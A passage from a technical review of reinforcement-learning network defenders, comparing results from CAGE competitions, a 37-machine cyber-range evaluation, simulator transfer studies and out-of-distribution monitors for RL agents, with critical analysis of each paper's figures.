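After reordering, the fixed-order version did almost as badly as random actions, which lose about 1,999 points. So passing messages on a graph is not enough. The final scoring must not depend on the order either.

On the original network, the version with a summary lost about 5% more points than the fixed-order version and 10% more than the competition winner. The first comparison better measures the performance lost to flexibility, because the winner also had hand-written rules. Over 100 steps against Meander, however, the version with a summary scored −16.5, slightly better than the winner's −16.6.

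The paper's main text gives 100,000 training episodes for these scores, but its appendix gives a million. The higher figure is probably correct, because a graph policy trained for 100,000 episodes in a separate experiment lost about 80 points. A million episodes is 100 million steps, compared with 2.5 million steps for the MiniCAGE policies described earlier.

Adding or removing one host usually made little difference. Removing an enterprise server hurt the version with local information, which rarely defended the user subnet, but hardly affected the version with a summary. Both versions had difficulty with eight additional user machines. They could run on the larger network without new weights, but they had not learned to protect so many entry points.

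The researchers also slowed the attackers by making them skip about half their turns. The competition winner's losses rose by as much as 1,982%, because it misclassified the slower Meander as B-line and switched to the wrong specialist. The fixed-order version of the graph-based defender, which had failed after reordering, did about as well as before or better. A policy that copes with an unfamiliar attacker can therefore still fail when labels change.

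CAGE 4 generates a new network for each episode, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each subnet. The graph-based entry, with five separately trained defenders, finished fifth in the competition and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. The organisers attributed much of the other learned entries' trouble to the changing networks.

### TERLA's fixed set of actions

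Dudman and Bull took a different approach to CAGE 4 with TERLA, a set of extensions to PPO. It also builds a graph, but it combines the information from all hosts into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. The policy then chooses among five actions:

- do nothing,
- check the least compromised host for malware,
- remove a malicious session from the most compromised host,
- restore the most compromised host,
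- place a decoy on the most compromised host.

A fixed rule finds the target by ranking hosts by their alerts, so the policy has to learn only when to restore a host, not which of up to 48 hosts to restore.

If hosts are tied, the rule picks the first in the list, so relabelling can still change the target. The rule also picks the host with the worst alerts, which may not be the best one to restore. A policy that scored each host could learn to protect a critical server before a badly infected laptop, but TERLA cannot.

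The researchers trained five TERLA policies, one for each part of the network, and a single policy that defended all five parts. They tested each approach over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Defender | Average return |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| PPO with TERLA's reward and timing changes only | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| PPO | −2,825 |
| TERLA, five policies | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one policy | −2,048 |

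The five TERLA policies did about as well as ordinary PPO, so the extensions did not noticeably reduce performance on these networks. They acted on only 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. The single policy did better still, probably because it could learn from all five parts of the network at once.

This shows that one policy can defend networks of different sizes. It is weaker evidence about unseen networks, because the single policy trained on the same five parts it later defended. The general layout stayed the same between episodes, although the number of active hosts varied. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the targeting rule. Ordinary PPO with the same rule would be a useful comparison.

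### Training on many variants

A designer who cannot build a kind of change into the policy's structure can include it in training. Domain randomisation draws a new environment $M$ from a chosen distribution $p$ for each episode, or every few episodes, and looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M$. If a web server uses a different port in each variant, for example, the policy cannot rely on the port number to identify it.

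Meta-learning prepares a policy to learn quickly in a new environment. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, looks for starting weights $\phi$ from which a little practice is enough. For each training environment, it takes a practice step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that improves the return:

$$\phi'_M = \phi + \alpha \nabla_\phi J_M(\phi).$$

It then tests the adjusted weights $\phi'_M$ on new episodes and changes the starting weights to improve those results:

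$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta \nabla_\phi \sum_M J_M(\phi'_M),$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the step. Reptile, a cheaper method, moves the starting weights towards the adjusted ones.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined domain randomisation and MAML for penetration testing. Their agent first learned to break into a virtual machine with one known vulnerability and recorded what its scans found. A language model then wrote variants of these scan results, changing details such as ports, software versions and operating systems. Human experts checked that the variants were plausible, and the agent trained on them with MAML.

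The researchers repeated this for 20 vulnerabilities. For each one, they changed the real virtual machine in three ways and tested the agent on the altered versions without further training.

| Training | Successful attacks on altered machines |
|---|---|
| April, an earlier method | 14% |
| PPO on the original machine | 44% |
| Three variants with MAML | 83% |
| Five variants with MAML | 92% |
| Eight variants with MAML | 91% |

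Agents trained with MAML on as few as three variants succeeded nearly twice as often as PPO. The study doesn't show how much MAML contributed, because it did not try ordinary PPO with the same variants. The tests allowed no practice, so much of the gain could have come from the variety of the training alone. In a separate test, the agents could keep learning after they moved to a machine with a different vulnerability. Training there took 40% less time than starting from scratch, not counting the earlier training.

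All of these variants concerned single hosts, so an agent that learned to ignore port numbers might still fail on a new network layout. Later work randomised whole networks. *The MAL Simulator* created 30 smaller networks from different subsets of an inventory of 37 virtual machines. A graph-based attacker trained on 15 of these networks averaged −301 on the other 15, close to its −288 on the training networks. The best simple search method averaged −717 on the unseen networks. The attacker's similar scores on training and unseen networks are encouraging, but all 30 networks came from the same organisation's machines and shared much of their structure.

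They also trained defenders on randomly chosen networks, with random attack starting points and an attacker picked at random from three scripted ones. These defenders did much worse against the learned attacker, which favoured a faster route that raised fewer alerts. Domain randomisation had prepared them for combinations of conditions seen in training, and this attacker was outside that range.

### What generality costs

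A policy trained for many networks has the best average over them, but a specialist may do better on each one. In symbols,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\big[J_M(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\Big[\max_\pi J_M(\pi)\Big].$$

The right-hand side allows a different policy for each network. The two sides are equal if the policy can tell from its observations which network it is in, and can act accordingly. The policy will inevitably fall short when two networks look the same but need different actions. It can also fall short because training failed to find the best general behaviour.

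In the CAGE 2 results, the version with a summary lost 2.8 more points than the fixed-order version on the original network, but about 1,890 fewer after reordering. On these figures, it would be the better choice if the chance of a complete reordering were more than about 0.15%. An owner with a reliable inventory could prevent the reordering, and might then reasonably prefer the fixed-order policy until the network gained a host.

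Training for imperfect alerts had a greater downside in *The MAL Simulator*. One defender trained with perfect alerts, and another with 1% of alerts missing and a 1% chance of a false alert for each observable attack step.

| Training | Tested with perfect alerts | Tested with faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alerts | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Faulty alerts | −9,614 | −60,355 |

The second defender lost 3,113 more points under perfect alerts and 2,098 fewer under faulty ones. It is the better choice only if alerts are faulty at least 60% of the time. They probably are on a real network, since the emulated network behind these experiments had a false-alert rate of 1.7% even with no users present. But both defenders still did far worse with faulty alerts, so training with them gave little protection.

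Training against several attackers can also improve a defender's performance against one of them. King and colleagues found that a defender trained against both attackers did slightly better against Meander than one trained only against Meander. They link the weaker performance that can come with generality to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. Real networks are a small and similar group among those problems, so the theorem does not imply that a general policy must do worse on any of them.

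The best design still depends on the range of network sizes. Of the Yawning Titan policies trained on 40 nodes, the one given a network summary stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 nodes, but on larger networks its score fell faster than that of the policy given only local information. The local-only policy scored lower on the smaller networks, but it might suit an owner who expects the network to double in size.

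## Moving policies to other simulators and emulated networks

A policy that scores each host separately can run on a network of any size, including one made of real operating systems. But moving it out of the simulator changes the attacker, the alerts and the effects of each action all at once. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tests two graph-based policies, trained in a simulator, on defending 37 virtual machines. The researchers could find no related test on a network of this size.

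### Two hours under attack

The network runs in Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. The network imitates that of an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary data. Simulated employees exchange emails, open files and log in to other machines. A monitoring program called Wazuh collects log entries, and hand-written rules translate them into 11 types of attack step, such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. The policies receive only these attack steps and an inventory of the network.

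Every 30 seconds, the defender can power off one machine or cut it off from the other subnets. It cannot bring a machine back. The attacker is Lore, an automated tool that starts on a log server and has two hours. In its guided setting, Lore ignores machines that are off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chooses targets more randomly and can use more kinds of attack.

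An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, the defender loses the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings for every machine Lore controls, the availability rating for every machine that is off, and half the availability rating for every machine that is isolated. The penalty for an employee's workstation is therefore 7 per step if it is compromised, 5 if it is off and 2.5 if it is isolated. The raters knew what the network was for, but their ratings of importance do not establish that a compromised workstation is 1.4 times as bad as one that is off.

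The two policies were trained the same way as the pair of defenders from *The MAL Simulator* described earlier, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% alert errors. Each was trained for 2 million simulated steps, and training both took about two hours.

Nyberg and colleagues compared these policies with a hand-written rule that disables whatever an alert points to, with no defence, and with five people with experience analysing logs. They ran 134 episodes, some with simulated employees and some without. The table shows average returns, where zero is a perfect score.

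| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | −2,875 | Not tested | −2,956 |
| Policy trained with noise | −7,779 | −8,597 | −3,214 | −5,812 |
| No defence | −11,020 | −10,875 | −2,904 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −11,586 | −12,157 | −4,721 | −9,525 |
| Policy trained without noise | −12,422 | −14,270 | −6,307 | −13,205 |

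Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender, with or without users. Against the exploratory attacker, only the noise-trained policy did better than doing nothing. It was also the only learned policy that was more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, although the paper's abstract describes both learned policies that way. The other learned policy did worse than the rule in all four settings.

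Even the noise-trained policy's lead is uncertain. With users present and the exploratory attacker, its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745, because in some episodes it let Lore into the employees' subnet. Each automated defender played about 30 episodes, or roughly eight per setting. With that much variation and so few episodes, a lead of 2,278 over doing nothing would arise by chance about one time in five. The lead without users was larger, so the two results together are stronger evidence, though still borderline.

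### How false alerts took machines offline

Splitting the returns into their two parts shows where the automated defenders lost points. These are the average costs with users present.

| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: defence | Guided: attack | Guided: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |
| Policy trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
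| No defence | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Policy trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |

All of them were good at stopping Lore. Against the exploratory attacker, the policy trained without noise kept attack costs as low as the people did, but its defence cost was almost 12 times as high as theirs. Against the guided attacker, its defence cost averaged about 49 per step over 240 steps, as if ten workstations had been off for the entire two hours.

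Most of the unnecessary shutdowns came from false alerts. To measure these, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker and counted every reported attack step as false. On each time step, an attack step had a 1.7% chance of being falsely reported without users on the network and a 3.3% chance with them. The noise-trained policy was trained with a 1% rate. The simulated networks had about 260 observable attack steps on average, so the policy saw roughly three false alerts per time step in training. A network of the same size would produce between eight and nine at the 3.3% rate measured on the range.

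Since the defender cannot bring a machine back online after shutting it down, an early mistake adds to the penalty on every step until the episode ends. A false alert on a workstation ten minutes into an episode can lead to a shutdown that loses the defender 5 points on each of the remaining 220 steps, or 1,100 in total. In CAGE 2, needlessly restoring a host loses only one point, and the host is then available again.

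Against the guided attacker, adding users roughly doubled the losses of the rule and of the policy trained without noise, and raised their attack costs by more than half. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore gained time while these defenders dealt with false alerts. This is plausible because a defender can act on only one machine every 30 seconds. Adding users made less difference against the exploratory attacker, whose own scans of the employees' subnet already set off alerts there.

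Training with a 3.3% false-alert rate might help, but nobody has tested this, and an average rate doesn't show where the false alerts occur. *The MAL Simulator* acknowledges that false alerts in real networks are concentrated on certain attack steps and on employees' machines, while the simulator spreads them evenly. A policy trained on evenly spread false alerts cannot learn that an alert on a server is more reliable than one on a workstation. The translation rules add to the problem because they map most alerts to an attack step, whatever caused them. Nyberg and colleagues wrote the rules from a week of logs that included users and ordinary services, and accepted more false alerts in order to miss few attacks.

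### When acting is worth the cost

The ranking depends on how the reward weighs break-ins against outages. Suppose the owner multiplies all attack costs by $k$ and leaves defence costs alone. A defender with attack cost $a$ and defence cost $d$ then does better than inaction, with attack cost $a_0$, if

$$ka + d < ka_0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k > \frac{d}{a_0 - a}.$$

The threshold for the noise-trained policy against the guided attacker is $1{,}541/(2{,}904 - 1{,}673) \approx 1.25$ without users and $4{,}157/(2{,}883 - 1{,}655) \approx 3.4$ with them. The table gives the threshold for every defender. A value below 1 means the defender already beats inaction.

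| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 0.12 | Not tested | 1.10 |
| Policy trained with noise | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 3.39 |
| Hand-written rule | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 5.73 |
| Policy trained without noise | 1.14 | 1.37 | 2.63 | 8.13 |

Nyberg and colleagues report that attack costs would have to be roughly 30% higher for any of their agents to be worthwhile against the guided attacker. That factor of about 1.3 is close to the 1.25 without users but far from the 3.4 with them. Their calculation is hard to check because their definition of the weighted return doesn't match their description of it. They define it as $(1-\alpha)R_a + \alpha R_d$, where $R_a$ and $R_d$ are the attack and defence parts, so $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the attack part, but they describe $\alpha = 0$ as the case where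 only availability matters.

These thresholds come from re-scoring the policies' existing behaviour. A policy trained with higher attack costs would probably act more often, so its defence costs would change too.

With users present, the noise-trained policy scores 2,278 points more than inaction in an exploratory attack and 2,929 points less in a guided one, so it is better on average only if more than about 56% of attacks are exploratory.

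This calculation still assumes that an attack is always under way, as in every scored episode. On most real networks, a typical two-hour period contains no attack, and reacting to false alerts then brings only costs. If the noise-trained policy's defence cost in a quiet period were 4,157, the same as against the guided attacker, the policy would break even only if about 65% of all periods contained an exploratory attack. If the cost were a tenth of that, breaking even would still require an exploratory attack almost twice a day. Every training episode also began with an attacker present, so training gave the policy little incentive to learn that alerts can occur without an attack.

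### The five human operators

Three people faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one, all with users present. Against the exploratory attacker, the people's average loss was about a third of the noise-trained policy's. Two results are very few, but both (−2,617 and −3,133) were far better than the policy's average.

Against the guided attacker, human defenders had returns of −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, and only the first beat the −2,883 for no defence. Lore compromised so few valuable machines that almost any response incurred a larger penalty than it prevented. The automated defenders' failure in this setting is therefore weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it might seem.

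The people also had better information, because they could read the log entries in Wazuh's dashboard while the policies received only the translated attack steps. An entry that names a user and a command may be enough to recognise an administrator's routine work, but the translation discards those details. The people's advantage may therefore come partly from this extra information, which is part of the modelling gap described earlier. Giving them only the 11 types of attack step would separate the effect of the information from that of better judgement.

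### What the baseline exposed

In several early rounds, a fault left Lore doing almost nothing. The researchers were running only the learned policies and the hand-written rule at the time, and they credited these with blocking the attack. They found the fault when they added the do-nothing defender and it scored extremely well. After that, they ran Lore without a defender in the first time slot of each day to confirm that its attacks still worked.

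The simulator's predictions were also most clearly wrong about doing nothing. With noisy alerts in the simulator, the noise-trained policy came first, the rule second and the policy trained without noise third, all within about 2,100 points of one another. These three finished in the same order in all four settings on the range. Doing nothing came last in the simulator, almost 19,000 points behind third place. The simulated attackers worked through the entire network in episodes of at least 500 steps, so inaction was always disastrous there. A researcher using the simulator would have ranked the three active defenders correctly, but would not have learned that leaving the machines alone could be better.

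Throughout the evaluation, the log server where Lore starts was mistakenly not running Wazuh's monitoring software, so the defenders could neither see nor disable that machine. In the simulator without false alerts, the rule and the policy trained without noise had done well by switching off the attacker's first machine almost at once. They could not do this on the range, so Lore could always keep scanning from the log server, and the resulting alerts could lead the defenders to isolate workstations that Lore had not captured. Because of another error, alerts about connections between subnets never reached the policies. Results might improve with both faults corrected, though real networks also contain machines that nobody monitors.

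Nyberg and colleagues list other problems that a simulator would rarely contain:

- The first version of the isolation command also cut the machine's link to Wazuh, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from every machine it isolated.
- Simulated employees switched their machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers removed this ability.
- Some shutdown commands failed because message queues were full, but the defender's records showed them as successful.

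To test changes in the network, the researchers also removed a random selection of three machines before an episode. The removals had no significant effect on any defender, but this is a mild test because none of the three machines was on the guided attacker's route.

### Earlier tests on emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues found five earlier studies that both trained and tested network defenders on emulated machines, all with fewer than ten hosts. Iturbe and colleagues used four hosts and a digital measurement system, with 13 types of defensive action, and trained PPO and a DQN-type method directly on the machines. Their network had no users, and their paper does not mention false alerts. Anh Tuan Le and colleagues used five hosts, as did Kyriakopoulos and colleagues later. Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer used four, and Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant applied nearly the same method to an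 aircraft's systems. Every policy was designed for a fixed set of machines. Success on four machines without users does not show how a policy would handle the false alerts that caused most of the losses on the larger network.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* trained policies in simulation and tested them on an emulated network. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, extended this approach to larger networks by splitting the problem into one small game per machine. To build the simulator, they counted the alerts each machine produced in an emulated copy of the network while simulated clients used its services.

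This addresses one weakness of the 37-machine study, since each simulated machine has its own pattern of false alerts instead of the same 1% rate. However, it requires an emulated copy of the target network. The model also assumes that clients' behaviour follows a fixed statistical pattern, so the counts go out of date if working habits change.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes such measurements in detail. Its emulated network controls two water tanks. The attacker must break into one of three supervisory machines and learn how it controls the tanks before tampering with them. The defender sees only how many packets travel between parts of the network in each 30-second step, and can reset a machine, a tank's control process or everything.

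The traffic data covers 40,000 steps, or 14 days. The model has 52,500 combinations of network state and defensive action, and each would need an estimated 2,000 measurements. At 30 seconds per measurement, that would take about a century. The simulator therefore assumes that traffic depends only on the attacker's current action. It ran 5 million training steps in about an hour.

The best policy used a particle filter that keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them as new traffic arrives. The policy received the share of guesses in which each machine was scanned, compromised and so on. On the emulated network, its costs were close to those of a policy given the true state, for all three attackers tested. Policies that used only the latest observation or the latest four did worse.

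The best policy still did worse on the emulated network than in simulation, which Le and Stadler attribute to the simplifications in their model. One possible cause is the simulator's assumption that the defender's actions don't affect traffic, even though a reset changes a machine's address and the network must then send the new address to other machines.

These results look much better than those from the 37-machine network, but the task was easier in several ways. The policies faced the same attackers on the same network as in training. The defender loses 2 points once for resetting a healthy machine by mistake, but 10 points on every step until it resets a tampered tank, so it can tolerate many false alarms. Le and Stadler compared their policies with a hand-written rule only in simulation, and did not test a defender that does nothing. Such a defender would probably score badly with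 these penalties, but a simple rule might have done well on the emulated network too.

### From one simulator to another

Simulators describe networks in different ways, so a policy trained in one usually cannot run in another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tried to overcome this by training PPO attackers in CyberWheel and moving them to NetSecGame and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim without further training.

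Their basic method, feature matching, uses a hand-written translator. It converts each simulator's observations into a common list of how far the attack on each host has progressed. The policy chooses a host, and the translator picks the simulator's action for the next stage of the attack, so part of the attacker's skill is in the hand-written translator rather than the learned policy.

The extended method adds learned alignment, in which one neural network re-encodes the common list and a second predicts which simulator each observation came from. Training rewards the first network for making the second predict incorrectly. The alignment needs only observations from random play in both simulators. The table shows results for NetSecGame, the more similar of the two targets, from 1,500 episodes per method.

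| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not given | 0.2% | Not given |
| No matching | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 |
| Feature matching | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 |
| Feature matching and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 |

Both kinds of matching are clearly useful. With learned alignment, the policy won no more often in NetSecGame than with feature matching alone. Its win rate dropped less between simulators because it was much weaker in CyberWheel to begin with. Saika and colleagues treat the smaller drop as evidence that learned alignment captures what the two simulators have in common, but by that measure the policy with no matching would be the best of the three, since it lost only 8.2 points. Someone who wants to use the policy in NetSecGame should compare the win rates there, which are about equal for the two methods.

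CyberBattleSim differs more from CyberWheel, and learned alignment seems to have been decisive there. The attacker had to take over eight machines in a chain. With feature matching alone, it chose to do nothing almost every time, so it took no machines and won none of 20 episodes. It won all 20 with learned alignment. Even if the episodes were independent, 20 wins out of 20 would be consistent with a true win rate of about 86%. A chain also offers fewer choices than a branching network.

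The comparison may also overstate the benefit of learned alignment. Saika and colleagues describe the failed version as reshaping CyberBattleSim's raw observations to the policy's input length. The successful version also used the translation into stages of attack, so the translation could account for some or all of the improvement. Testing the full translation without learned alignment would show whether it does.

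Saika and colleagues also compared the transferred policies with a policy running on emulated machines, but only by how often each used five types of action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical proportions, was about 0.09 for the transferred policies and 0.11 for the original CyberWheel policy. This difference is small, and two attackers can use the same proportions of scans and exploits even if only one of them breaks in. The researchers leave full tests on emulated machines to later work, in which they expect problems from exploits that do not match the installed software and from services that respond differently each time.

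## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and limiting the harm

On the 37-machine network, the policy trained without false alerts kept disabling machines for two hours in response to false alerts. Its output looked the same as it had in training, with one action every 30 seconds, so an owner needs a separate monitor to get a warning. Containing the damage before any warning comes requires restricting what the policy can do.

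### Confident actions on unfamiliar inputs

A policy's neural network turns its action scores into probabilities for any input of the right length, including random bits. The policy cannot abstain unless a designer adds an action for referring the decision to someone.

A high probability does not mean that the input is familiar. Suppose a policy either restores a host or waits, and training has set the difference between the two scores to $2x - 3$, where $x$ is the number of alerts on the host. The probability of restoring is then

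$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-3)}}.$$

A policy's action probabilities don't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, a policy trained with zero, one or two alerts may restore the host with probability 5%, 27% or 73%, respectively. If a misconfigured monitoring tool then sends 20 alerts at once, the probability of restoring rises to almost 100%, even though this input is the furthest from the training data. A low probability is also an unreliable warning, because the policy may give two equally good decoys 50% each in a familiar situation.

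### Unusual observations and unusual transitions

To detect some unfamiliar conditions, a monitor has to compare whole transitions (the observation, the action and the next observation) with those seen in training. Suppose the defender restores a server, and the next observation shows the attacker in full control of it. Both observations were common in training, but the second never followed the first after a restore. A monitor that checked each observation separately would miss this. The restore command may have failed without anyone noticing, as some shutdown commands did on the cyber range.

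*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) classifies anomalies by their cause. A sensory anomaly, such as a broken log collector, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment behaves. A semantic anomaly, such as a new attacker, changes the transition function. An anomaly's cause does not determine which kind of monitor will detect it, since a broken log collector can produce ordinary-looking observations in an impossible order.

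*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on simulated robots and games. None of the tasks concerns security, but the comparison is unusually careful. The table shows results for five of the detectors, averaged over four types of fault. The delays are for a threshold that also flags about 4% to 5% of normal steps.

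| Detector | What it checks | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One observation | 38.5% | 53 |
| ACTI without actions | Two successive observations | 15.0% | 18 |
| ACTI | A transition with its action | 12.8% | 11 |
| DEXTER | A series of observations | 20.6% | 46 |
| DEXTER+C | DEXTER's scores, accumulated | 28.5% | 132 |

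ACTI, Mittag and colleagues' own method, learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and also to predict backwards. It compares the two predictions, measures how unusual the result is for that point in the episode, and averages this measure over 20 steps. A version without the backward prediction did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend it instead.

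Checking transitions clearly helped detection, but including the action added little. The researchers suggest this is because their policies nearly always took the same action in the same state. Delayed observations remained hard to detect. Given one faulty and one normal step, ACTI scored the faulty one higher only about 68% of the time in the two tasks that tested this, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a concern for network defence, where log entries often arrive late.

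Eight of the 15 detectors also falsely detected a change a third of the way through fault-free episodes, because their scores drifted as the episode went on. The study therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a matching normal episode. A test on a network simulator would need the same precaution, because the late stages of an attack look different from the early ones even when the attacker is familiar.

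Changes that build up slowly may call for adding up evidence over many steps. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

where $z_t$ is the anomaly score and $k$ is an allowance for normal variation, and raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues report that DEXTER detected anomalies in significantly fewer steps with this addition. In the later comparison it took almost three times as many. The later study set the threshold from the highest total in each normal episode, which is stricter than setting it from single steps, so the two results may differ mainly in how many false alarms each study allowed. More elaborate features may not be necessary either: *DEEDEE* (2025) uses two statistics in place of DEXTER's hundreds.

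### A monitor for CAGE 2

Most of these detectors are designed for continuous measurements such as speeds and angles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) presents one for CAGE 2, where observations and actions are discrete. The defender is a behaviour tree, a fixed hierarchy of checks and actions that runs at every step, with learned policies making some of the choices.

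The monitor learns by counting. The researchers ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against B-line, and again against Meander, and recorded every transition. This took about 27 hours per attacker. They call the result a probabilistic neural network, but it works like a lookup table. At each step, the monitor

1. looks up the previous observation and the defender's action,
2. finds every observation that followed them in the recorded runs, with its frequency,
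3. raises an alarm if the actual observation is not among them, or if its frequency is no higher than a threshold $\rho$.

To choose $\rho$, the researchers ran 1,000 more episodes against each attacker and counted those with at least one alarm.

| Threshold $\rho$ | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The paper is unclear about whether the frequency is a share of all recorded transitions or only of those that began with the same observation and action. The jump in the table fits only the first reading, because an outcome with a conditional probability below one in 100,000 could hardly appear in every 100-step episode. Under the first reading, a threshold of 0.00001 flags any transition that occurred about ten times or fewer in a million steps. Each of these transitions is rare, but there are so many of them that every Meander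 episode contained at least one. Samaddar and colleagues therefore set the threshold, $\rho$, to zero, so that the monitor flags only transitions that were never recorded.

The stated aim is to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts. In the experiments, however, the defender automatically restored the affected machine, then switched to the policy for the new attacker if it had one.

They tested this with an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random step. They report that the monitor flagged the switch on the next step. With the automatic restore, each episode had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without it, the network kept moving into states that were new to the monitor, even after the defender changed policies. When they removed the B-line policy and its table to make B-line an unknown attacker, the monitor still flagged the switch promptly, but many more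 unfamiliar transitions followed.

This result is encouraging for a sudden change between two very different attackers. But the paper does not report how many switches the monitor missed, and it counts unfamiliar transitions instead of measuring damage. Restoring a machine returns it to a state that was common in training, so a restore would reduce that count even if it did not stop the attack.

The monitor would also miss the drift described earlier, in which Meander's share of attacks grows from 20% to 60%, because every transition is familiar if the tables cover both attackers. The change would be visible only in how often transitions occur. If a transition occurred on 2% of steps in training and now occurs on 6%, a thousand steps will contain it about 60 times instead of 20, far more than chance would explain if the steps are roughly independent. An attacker may also try to stay within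 the behaviour that a monitor treats as familiar.

Adding a fourteenth host to the network would cause the opposite problem by making every observation unfamiliar, because the table matches all 52 bits exactly. Moving to a real network could have a similar effect wherever the simulator was wrong. Recording a million steps on the real network instead would take 347 days at 30 seconds per step.

### How false alarms add up

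An alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes sounds negligible, but a deployed monitor never stops checking. At 30 seconds a step, it makes 2,880 checks a day. If each check raises a false alarm with probability $q$, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent checks is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n,$$

and the expected number is $nq$. The first two rows of the table use rates estimated from the CAGE 2 monitor at $\rho = 0$, and the last uses the 5% threshold common in the robot experiments. The final column supposes that conditions truly change once a month and that the monitor always notices, with a single alarm.

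| False alarms per check | Chance in 100 steps | Per day | Per 30 days | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (B-line) | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.9 | 54% |
| 0.015% (Meander) | 1.5% | 0.4 | 13 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3 | 86 | 1% |
| 1% | 63% | 29 | 864 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 99% | 144 | 4,320 | 0.02% |

At Meander's rate, 13 of every 14 alarms are false, even if the detector misses nothing. Someone could check three alarms a week, but nobody would check 144 a day. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that even fairly low false-positive rates can lead people to ignore warnings. Both of the low rates come from the simulator that supplied the monitor's table, so they are probably the best the monitor will achieve.

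Waiting for several alarms before responding reduces the number of responses to false alarms. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of steps, the chance of three or more in any given ten steps is about 0.01%. The actual reduction would be smaller, since whatever triggers a false alarm on one step is usually still present on the next, so false alarms tend to cluster. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to a real change by at least three steps.

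### Malware that changes over time

Malware detectors face a slower kind of change, called concept drift. Malware authors alter their programs to avoid detection, and ordinary developers add features, so the files a detector scans become steadily less like those it was trained on.

Earlier detectors based on reinforcement learning treated a series of unrelated files as one episode. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a modelling error. Training then credits each verdict with the rewards from later files. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards together have about 49 times the variance of a single reward. PPO reduces this noise but does not remove it.

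The way these episodes end causes a bias as well. In the version that the researchers tested, a correct verdict earns 1 for malware and 0.1 for a harmless file, a wrong one loses the same amount, and missing a piece of malware ends the episode. If one file in ten is malware, a good detector earns about 0.19 per file, so the files still to come are worth up to

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.19}{1 - 0.99} \approx 18.8.$$

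The detector therefore loses almost 20 points, instead of 1, for missing a piece of malware. When it judges files one at a time, a file is worth flagging if the chance that it is malware exceeds about 9%. In the chained version, that threshold can fall to about 1% without anyone having chosen to lower it.

DRMD treats each file as a separate one-step episode. The policy uses the file's features to classify it as harmless or malware, or rejects it and sends it to a person for labeling. A correct classification earns a reward, and a wrong one incurs an equal penalty. Both are ten times larger for malware, and they are larger for more recent files in the training data.

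The reward for rejecting a file depends on the verdict the policy would otherwise have given. Let $m$ be the size of the reward or penalty for that verdict, and ignore a small fixed penalty for rejecting.

| | Preferred verdict is right | Preferred verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give it | $+m$ | $-m$ |
| Reject the file | $-10m$ | $+0.1m$ |
| Give the opposite verdict | $-m$ | $+m$ |

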